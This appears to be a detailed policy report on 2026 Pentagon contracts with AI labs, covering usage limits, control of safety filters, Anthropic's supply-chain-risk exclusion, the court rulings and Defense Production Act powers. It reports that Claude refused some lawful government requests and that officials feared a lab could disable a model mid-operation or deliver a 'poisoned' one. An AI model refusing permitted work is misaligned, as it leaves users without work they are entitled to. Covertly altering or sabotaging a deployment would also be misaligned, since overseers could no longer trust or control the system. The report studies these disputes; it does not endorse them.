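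The contract forbids using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." The clause doesn't forbid this use where no such requirement applies. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which leaves the Pentagon to decide what level is appropriate. OpenAI also argues that its models run only in the cloud, and it believes a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. That may be so, but a cloud model can still help officers choose targets, as the models in Maven do.

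The first version of the surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics quickly found a gap, because US agencies can lawfully buy location records and other personal data from brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that analyzing enough of this data with AI could amount to mass surveillance. On March 2 OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans and extended the ban to purchased data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

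The amendment closed the gap on purchased data but left the word "intentionally" open to dispute. Suppose an analyst asks a model to trace a foreign suspect's contacts, and the answer includes the movements of 50 Americans. The Pentagon could argue that it had not broken the clause because the analyst was trying to trace a foreigner. Tillipman warns that the word could make the ban ineffective unless the full contract defines domestic surveillance or sets rules for such incidental results.

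OpenAI says later changes in law or policy won't loosen its limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. The published excerpt gives a date for only one of those rules, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days, so the two sides may now use different versions to interpret the weapons clause.

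OpenAI's strongest protection is technical. It says it keeps full control of its "safety stack," the filters and other safeguards that run with the model, and that staff with security clearances will help oversee the system. OpenAI also says it could end the contract if the government broke it.

The Pentagon seems to have wanted AI that refused fewer requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document in The Intercept's files included a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says the document was an early Pentagon draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that this was the signed version, then withdrew the statement within hours. The terms OpenAI signed in February are therefore uncertain, but its own account confirms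 that the Pentagon requested minimal refusal rates.

### What Google and the others accepted

Google has not published its contract. The known wording comes from the technology news site The Information, and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* gives the fullest version. Google and the Pentagon agree that they do not intend the system for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that it "should not be used" for either purpose "without appropriate human oversight and control." Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making," and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

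Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's in that it mentions target selection, but it is weaker in most other respects. "Should not" is softer than OpenAI's "shall not," and the closing phrase about oversight could permit even mass surveillance if the Pentagon considered the oversight appropriate. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions," according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google told 9to5Google that it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for these purposes without appropriate human oversight.

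Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's. The lawful use standard is probably similar across these agreements, but not every term can be, because OpenAI says it controls its own safeguards. Oracle (2026) announced an agreement "for lawful use" and mentioned no further limits.

| Company | Permitted use | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Control over safeguards |
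|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Bans intentional domestic surveillance, and independent control of weapons where rules require a human | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google | All lawful use | Uses "should not" occur without appropriate oversight | Google must adjust them on request |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Lawful operational use | Not public | Not public |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | Lawful operational use | Not public | Not public |
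| Anthropic (terms it sought) | Lawful uses outside its two bans | Explicit bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic |

These differences also determine who can check how the military uses a model. OpenAI says its filters and cleared staff let it verify compliance independently. A filter screens requests and answers, but it may not reveal where records came from or what officers did with the result. Google has no publicly known comparable right to check. A lab whose model runs inside another company's software may see even less.

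### When a safeguard blocks a lawful request

Suppose officers ask a model to rank possible targets from drone footage, and a person will approve any strike. Pentagon lawyers consider the request lawful, but the lab's filter blocks it. Under Google's reported terms, Google must help adjust the filter if the Pentagon asks. OpenAI's account suggests that its filter would stay in place until OpenAI chose to change it. Tillipman asks whether the permission for all lawful uses or the lab's control of its safeguards would prevail in such a contract, and OpenAI's published wording doesn't settle the question.

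In June, Trump gave the Pentagon stronger grounds for its position. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. OpenAI's right to update its filters could conflict with that policy if an update blocked something the military had been doing. Warren asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's terms had changed between February and May, but the Pentagon has not published an answer.

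The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that agencies could do this either "for default," which means the company is at fault, or "for convenience," which requires no fault. The instruction also covers subcontractors, so a lab could lose military work it does only through Palantir or a cloud company. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

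Competition between labs makes it easier for the Pentagon to do without a lab that refuses its terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in March that good models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them." He also expected at least one rival, presumably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. OpenAI may therefore keep control over its safeguards only while its models are clearly better than its rivals'.

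### Whether any contract came with compute

None of the published terms provides a lab with compute, accredited space or financing. According to the May announcement, the eight companies "will provide resources" to deploy their technology on classified networks, which suggests that the companies are supplying the Pentagon rather than the reverse. Those resources could include engineers and software as well as chips, and the Pentagon gave no quantities. No published clause requires a lab to reserve a fixed amount of capacity, although one could be redacted.

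The January memorandum is consistent with this. In it, Hegseth promised substantial Pentagon investment in compute but also planned to "leverage the hundreds of billions in private sector capital investment" already going into AI. The 30-day rule could be hard to meet for the same reason. Classified networks would need enough chips to run each new model within weeks of its release, when the lab's commercial customers also want to use it.

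The 2025 awards would pay for very little of this. Even if a lab received the full $200 million ceiling and spent it all on compute, it could rent only about 2,200 chips for two years at the price Anthropic pays SpaceX. That is less than 1% of what Anthropic rents from SpaceX alone.

Labs may benefit more from the Pentagon's deals with cloud companies. A lab without accredited buildings could run its model in facilities that Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle already operates for classified work. The lab would avoid the cost of building its own facilities but would depend on a cloud company for one more service.

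The June memorandum directs agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, which could include vetting staff, sharing intelligence about threats and improving security at data centers. It also orders a plan to give national security agencies enough compute, including new high-security facilities if Congress pays for them. Those facilities would serve the government's own work, so a lab could not count on them for training or research.

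### Who should set the rules

Tillipman objects to all of these deals on the grounds that contracts are a poor way to govern military AI. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can amend it in private, whereas a law applies to every company until Congress changes it. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote their surveillance terms within days, after a public backlash, and Altman announced the new wording on social media.

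Contracts are also hard to enforce in time. The government decides what is lawful at the moment it uses the model, and a lab that disagrees may wait months or years for a ruling. Ending the contract can't undo past uses and may not prevent further ones. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

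The Pentagon responds that elected leaders, not companies, should make these decisions. Michael argued that the military's rules can't be "in the hands of one private company" (Toh and Mullins). A federal appeals court took a similar view in September when it upheld one of the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary of war must determine "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

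This argument is persuasive for battlefield decisions. A lab usually doesn't know the intelligence behind an operation, and voters can't remove its executives. It would also be dangerous for a company to switch off a tool in the middle of a mission.

The argument is less persuasive where elected lawmakers have not made a decision or can't see the terms. No law bans lethal autonomous weapons, and Congress has not stopped agencies from buying Americans' data, so "any lawful use" terms leave most of the choice to the executive branch. Warren was still asking for the full text of the eight agreements two months after the Pentagon announced them. Tillipman doesn't want labs to govern the military either, and would leave these questions to Congress and the courts. Toh and Mullins propose that the government rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee AI, so that it depends less on any company's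 terms.

### What the fiscal 2027 defense bill would change

Congress could settle some of this in its annual defense policy bill, but the main purchasing provisions in the House and Senate versions cover how the Pentagon buys, not what it may do with a model. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the two versions as they stood in July.

| Issue | House version | Senate version |
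|---|---|---|
| Buying commercial products | Limits the extra government clauses in these contracts and speeds up earlier reforms | Tests the use of commercial buying experts on certain programs |
| Government purpose rights | Makes them the default | Makes them the default, with a narrower scope |

The House's proposed limit on extra contract clauses could help labs that sell models as commercial products keep more of their ordinary terms. It could also conflict with the Pentagon's standard "any lawful use" clause. Its effect would depend on which clauses the final law covered and whether the law treated access to a model as a commercial product.

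Government purpose rights let the government use and modify technical data or software for its own purposes and share it with other contractors for government work. Both chambers included these rights in their bills alongside measures to help the military repair its own equipment. If the rights applied to a model that a lab had customized with Pentagon money, the Pentagon might be able to hire another company to maintain the custom parts. The Senate text doesn't specify how the rights would pass down to commercial suppliers and subcontractors, which could matter to a lab that sells through Palantir.

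The bill is not yet law. POGO, a watchdog group that has followed the negotiations, describes it as almost done.

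## How excluding a lab from military supply can threaten its compute

Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" clause, and in 2026 the Pentagon excluded it from military supply. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. This ban threatened Anthropic's compute because its largest chip and cloud suppliers are military contractors. Losing the Pentagon as a customer would not by itself have reduced its access to chips. A federal court blocked the ban within a month, and the government later conceded that no statute supported it. A narrower exclusion still keeps Anthropic's Claude models out of the Pentagon's own supply chain.

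### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a mostly undisputed history. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work that ran on other contractors' platforms. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting process and received a top secret facility clearance while those two bans were in place.

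The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

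Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the bans. In a later risk memo, he described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain." The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the two restrictions. Those restrictions existed only in the contract, since Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical way to enforce its policy.

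### The ultimatum and the February 27 directives

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

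Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out.

Hegseth posted his own directive a little over an hour later. He ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and said the company would keep serving the department for up to six months. He also announced that, effective immediately, no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic."

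Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration later issued stop-work orders.

The formal paperwork took two business days. Michael completed a four-page risk memo on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the determination the next day. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department.

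### How a ban on contractors could reach the chips

An ordinary exclusion limits what a company can sell to the government, but Hegseth's ban also restricted other companies' dealings with Anthropic. The ban covered "any commercial activity," which would include renting servers to Anthropic, selling it chips, investing in it and buying its models, even when this had nothing to do with the military.

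| Company | What Anthropic gets from it | Its business with the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Chips, cloud capacity and investment | Cloud services, including for classified work |
| Google | Chips, cloud capacity and investment | Gemini on GenAI.mil and classified networks |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity and investment | Approved for classified AI work |
| SpaceX | Data center capacity since May 2026 | Satellite contracts, and Grok on classified networks |
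| Nvidia | Chips, through providers such as SpaceX | Approved for classified AI work |

Amazon and Google owned most of the chips Anthropic was using when the ban began. If both had followed the ban literally, Anthropic would have lost most of the computing capacity it needed to train its models and serve its customers. Its exposure has not shrunk since. Amazon, Google's parent, Microsoft and SpaceX account for about 82% of the cloud purchases that Anthropic had committed to by October.

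A supplier would have had to choose between keeping Anthropic as a customer and keeping its military business. Anthropic, for example, now pays SpaceX more than twice as much each year as SpaceX's two Space Force awards from May are worth in total, but SpaceX has other military business to protect. If Amazon or Google had dropped Anthropic, it would also have damaged a company it had invested in.

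Anthropic could have turned to providers with no military customers. They could even have used Nvidia chips, because Nvidia would have been dealing with them and not with Anthropic. However, few such providers have close to the capacity of Amazon or Google. The ban's wording might also have caused other problems. For example, an electric utility that serves an Army base is a military supplier, so it arguably couldn't have sold power directly to an Anthropic data center.

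The ban also conflicted with the rest of Hegseth's directive. He wanted Anthropic to serve the Pentagon for six more months, but Claude Gov reached the department through contractors that the ban required to stop dealing with Anthropic. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case and its docket, Anthropic pointed out a similar contradiction in court.

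A social media post gave suppliers a reason to put off signing new contracts with Anthropic until their lawyers knew what the post meant. Delay alone can hurt a lab that is growing as fast as Anthropic, even though suppliers probably wouldn't have switched off its servers because of a post.

### Whether Anthropic lost any capacity

The ban stood for 27 days. Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the California court issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily stopped the government from carrying out the ban, the president's directive and one of the two formal designations.

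It is not publicly known whether any chip or cloud supplier held back capacity during those 27 days. Lin's ruling describes harms involving customers and investors, and mentions no loss of chips or data center space. Defense contractors reviewed their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it.

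Later events suggest the dispute did no lasting damage to Anthropic's compute supply. On May 1 the Pentagon approved Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX for classified AI work, even though the first three were already Anthropic's suppliers or investors. Within days, SpaceX agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic then spent almost as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter as it had in the first half of the year.

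All of this happened while the injunction protected Anthropic's suppliers, so it doesn't show that the ban would have been harmless. Lin gave Anthropic's revenue growth little weight for the same reason when the government cited that growth as evidence that the company had suffered no stigma. The clearest case is SpaceX's contract, which the text of the ban would have prohibited.

### Two designations under two laws

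The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two statutes, so two courts have ruled on what looks like a single decision. The older statute is section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, and the newer is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose main provision is section 4713 of title 41.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
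| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies use |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

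Under both laws, Hegseth had to find in writing that exclusion was necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures weren't reasonably available. The 2018 law also requires advance notice and a chance to respond, but an agency head can delay both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.

Neither law mentions a contractor's unrelated business with the excluded company. The 2018 law allows actions such as barring a supplier from agency contracts and barring subcontracts that use it to perform work for the agency, so it can apply if Amazon uses Claude to do a job for the Pentagon. When Amazon rents chips to Anthropic, however, it is supplying the excluded company, and that service doesn't enter the Pentagon's supply chain.

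### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

On August 27, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, finding that the undisputed facts were enough to decide them without a trial. The case covered the president's directive, Hegseth's directive and the designation under section 3252.

The contractor ban was the easiest part of the case. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for it but argued that his post announcing it had no legal effect. Lin disagreed, because Hegseth had issued the order in unqualified terms and had never withdrawn it. The Pentagon also has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have enforced the ban by quietly not hiring companies that ignored it.

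On the designation itself, Lin held that section 3252 is directed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code. But Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. Michael's memo warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it couldn't, and the government did not rebut it. A deployed model doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic has no access to alter it or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test and approve any new model before it replaces the old one.

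By the summer, the government was instead arguing that Anthropic might deliver a future model that it had secretly "poisoned." Lin replied that many suppliers of military software could try the same thing, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models. The only concern specific to Anthropic was that officials no longer trusted it.

Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its records contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

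Lin found that national security was a pretext, based partly on these defects, the email saying a deal was close, and the government's later talks with Anthropic about Mythos, a new model with uses in cybersecurity. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and had violated its right to due process by acting before the company could respond.

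Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its argument that the president had violated the separation of powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company.

### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend that exclusion while the case continued. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

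On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by 2 to 1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a risk under the law.

The majority reasoned mainly that the Pentagon couldn't be sure Claude would do what it needed, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and those restrictions had blocked government users more than once. The company and the Pentagon had also recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

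The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. It agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January. The Pentagon excluded the company only after it rejected the contract term.

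Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, the statute didn't authorize the exclusion, so she did not decide the free speech question. Her remarks at the May hearing suggest why. She told Anthropic's lawyer, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," and called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

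### Where the two courts disagree

Part of the difference comes from the wording of the two statutes. One refers to "an adversary," which is a hard label to apply to a US company with a top secret clearance. The other refers to "any person," which certainly includes Anthropic, and it uses "manipulate" instead of "subvert," a broader word that needn't imply bad faith. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though the law's legislative history shows that Congress had other threats in mind.

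The judges also interpreted the same incidents differently. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California court noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The disagreement over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in it while talking to another contractor. Amodei told the Pentagon before February 27 that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The appeals majority saw such incidents as reasons to doubt that Claude would perform when needed, while Lin found that they gave no reason to expect sabotage.

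The opacity of AI models mattered more to the appeals judges. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas added that the AI the Pentagon would need three months later would be totally different from the current version, so testing today's Claude could give it only limited reassurance. That concern is reasonable for a buyer, but it applies to every lab. OpenAI says it controls the filters on the models it supplies to the Pentagon. If built-in restrictions and an opaque model were enough to make a lab a supply chain risk, the Pentagon could exclude OpenAI too.

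The free speech rulings depend partly on which side had to prove causation. The majority required Anthropic to show that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin first asked whether speech was a substantial motive, then required the government to prove that it would have excluded Anthropic anyway. Lin had direct evidence of motive in Michael's memo, which said the risk had increased as Anthropic acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

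The majority's timeline explains the exclusion persuasively. The Pentagon demanded a contract term, Anthropic refused it, and the Pentagon stopped buying. But the timeline poorly explains the contractor ban, which the D.C. Circuit didn't have to judge. A buyer that can't get the terms it wants doesn't need to stop other companies from renting servers to the seller.

### The rehearing petition and the government's appeal

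On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling on the parallel designation.

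In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The court had not decided the petition by November 20, when Morse made the prediction. Morse bases it on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and each involved a different law. Even if the full court agrees to rehear the case, the exclusion will remain in effect until the court suspends it or rules against it.

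In the California case, the government appealed the March injunction on April 2 but didn't ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. Lin's August judgment goes further than the March injunction because it decides the claims and entitles Anthropic to permanent relief. Lin refused the government's request to delay the permanent injunction by seven days. If the Ninth Circuit reversed the August judgment, the designation under section 3252 and the president's directive could take effect again. The contractor ban would be harder to revive because the government has stopped defending it.

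### Which restrictions bind in December 2026

The table assumes that no appeals court has paused Lin's judgment.

| Measure | What it would restrict | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | Pentagon purchases of Claude, and contractors' use of Claude in work for the Pentagon | In force |
| Designation under section 3252 | Anthropic's supply of products for national security systems | Unlawful, according to the California court |
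| President's directive | Use of Anthropic's products by any federal agency | Agencies may not enforce it |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | Any business between Anthropic and companies that serve the military | Unlawful, and the government concedes that it had no statutory basis |

In practice, the first row is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon. Anthropic's victory over the section 3252 designation doesn't let it sell there again, because the 2018 law covers the same systems and more. Vincent reported that the department expected to finish moving its classified AI work off Claude by October.

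The exclusion affects only some of what a cloud company does with Anthropic. Amazon cannot supply Claude to the Pentagon or use it to carry out a Pentagon contract. Amazon can still sell Claude to a hospital, use it to write software for its online store, and rent chips to Anthropic. It is less clear whether Claude becomes part of the military's supply chain if Amazon's engineers use it to improve a general cloud service that the Pentagon later buys.

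Civilian agencies can use Claude again, but they don't have to. Their contractors can also use it on civilian work, unless the agency's own contract prohibits it.

### Choosing a supplier and punishing one

Both courts accept that the Pentagon may stop buying from Anthropic. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice," and the injunction did not require it to use Claude. Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier. If Hegseth had only let the contract end, Anthropic would have had little basis to sue.

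Lin asked whether the government had used only the power of a customer. A government acts as a customer when it ends a contract or declines to award one, and courts give it more room to do so, even when the contractor's speech is part of the reason. In Lin's view, the February 27 directives went beyond that power because they barred Anthropic from every agency and tried to control private companies' dealings with each other. They also made a public example of Anthropic, which could deter other AI companies from criticizing the government.

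The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the Pentagon more freedom as a customer, allowing it both to stop buying from a lab directly and to require thousands of other companies to keep the lab's models out of their military work. A lab might lose sales it had made through contractors such as Palantir, even if those contractors had no complaint about the lab.

A lab can lose all its sales for military work and still keep its chips, provided that military contractors can supply it through the rest of their business. That separation is hard to enforce, because the Pentagon could pass over a cloud company for serving Anthropic and might never have to give the reason. The May approvals suggest that it hasn't done this to Anthropic's largest suppliers. A smaller provider that depended on one military contract would be more vulnerable.

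### How other companies have responded

Most of the technology industry sided with Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, as did Industry Trade Associations (2026), a group of four that includes TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). In the California case, trade associations said that the government's actions had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that contractors had no clear guidance on products they had built with Claude's help.

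*Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) gave CCIA's first reaction on the day of the appeals ruling. A week later, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argued that the decision widens the meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic and want it to keep growing, but they also sell to the Pentagon and could face the same kind of exclusion.

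The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case. In its response to Lin's ruling, AFPI accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. It objected to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." This is a stronger argument against Anthropic's contract terms than for the contractor ban, because a lab that has left military systems can no longer veto how they are used.

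Some contractors may now go further than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A company with only a few military contracts might find this simpler than separating its military and civilian work. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* also predicts that the ruling will make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon.

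Contractors may legally buy Claude for civilian work, but their caution about doing so could eventually affect Anthropic's compute. If enough customers left, Anthropic would have less revenue but would still owe its cloud providers for the chips.

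## Whether the government can compel a lab to supply or change a model

Before the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions on surveillance and weapons. No public record shows that he issued such an order, and no court has ruled on whether the act allows one. The government has a strong case for making a lab serve it ahead of other customers, but a much weaker one for making a lab retrain its model. Hegseth seems to have wanted the existing model without the restrictions, and lawyers disagree about whether the act lets the government require that.

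### The threat and four possible demands

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth warned at the February 24 meeting that the Pentagon might use the act to designate Anthropic essential to national security. An Associated Press article by Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, said the threat could mean that the Pentagon would strike the restrictions from the contract or make Anthropic adapt the model to work without built-in safety limits.

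The difference matters because the two bans were only contract terms. Claude Gov's monitoring safeguard recorded risk scores but couldn't block requests, although the model's training might have led it to refuse some.

Suppose the Pentagon wants Claude to direct drones that fire without a person's approval. It could make four demands, listed here from least to most intrusive.

| Demand | What Anthropic would have to do | Main legal question |
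|---|---|---|
| Serve the government first | Process the Pentagon's requests before other customers' | Few doubts if the lab already sells the service |
| Sell to the government at all | Accept a contract it would rather decline | Whether it already supplies what the Pentagon ordered |
| Drop usage restrictions | Supply the same model without the contract's bans | Whether the bans are part of the product |
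| Retrain the model | Build a version that doesn't refuse the task | Whether the act can require a new product |

### Serving the government first

The main legal text, *Priority in contracts and orders* in the US Code, lets the president require that defense contracts "take priority over performance under any other contract or order." Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, considers this power well established and notes that the government regularly uses it to buy software and IT services. A lab short of chips would have to answer the Pentagon's requests before those of other customers.

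The act covers services as well as goods, and a lab sells access to its model as a service, so a lab would have only a weak argument that Congress wrote the act for factories and raw materials.

But priority alone wouldn't have given Hegseth what he wanted. A rated order entitles the government only to the terms that comparable customers get. Anthropic's commercial customers already had more restrictions than the Pentagon did, so a rated order on Anthropic's usual terms would have left the two bans in place.

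### Selling to the government at all

The statute also lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of defense contracts by anyone he finds capable of performing them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) implements this power by requiring suppliers to accept rated orders. A supplier may use the optional grounds for rejecting an order only if it doesn't discriminate among customers. A lab that sells its model to banks and hospitals would therefore have trouble refusing the Pentagon the same service on the same terms.

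The lab's best textual argument is based on the statute's wording, which grants the power to require acceptance of orders "for the purpose of assuring such priority." A lab could argue that this lets the government put its orders ahead of others but not force a company to become a military supplier. The regulation is based on a broader reading, and courts have rarely had to choose between the two.

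A lab would have better grounds to refuse if it had kept the model entirely for its own use, or if the Pentagon ordered something the lab had never sold, such as a version for classified networks. Anthropic could not have made either argument about Claude Gov, because the Pentagon was already using it.

The government's case would be strongest if a lab tried to withdraw a model during a military operation. An order to keep supplying the model for a few months would involve an existing product, customer and terms. Anthropic never gave the Pentagon a reason to issue such an order.

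### Dropping the usage restrictions

The government would say that Claude without the two bans is the same product, since removing them changes the contract but not the model or its abilities. A supplier may normally reject a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment," but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Hegseth would therefore have needed Commerce's help to override Anthropic's terms with a rated order.

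The government could also rely on its power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary or appropriate. Read broadly, those words would let the president decide how the Pentagon may use Claude.

Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of what it sells and that it offers nobody a version without them. This argument is supported by the fact that the two bans had been in the Pentagon's usage policy from the start. But Anthropic had agreed to give up most of its other restrictions, and the government could cite those concessions as evidence that usage restrictions are ordinary contract terms, negotiable like a price.

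Experts disagree about who would win. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Rozenshtein that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government. Joel Dodge, who had earlier proposed using the act to buy chips for a public cloud, told the Associated Press that the government would probably lose. He said the act had never dictated a company's terms of service.

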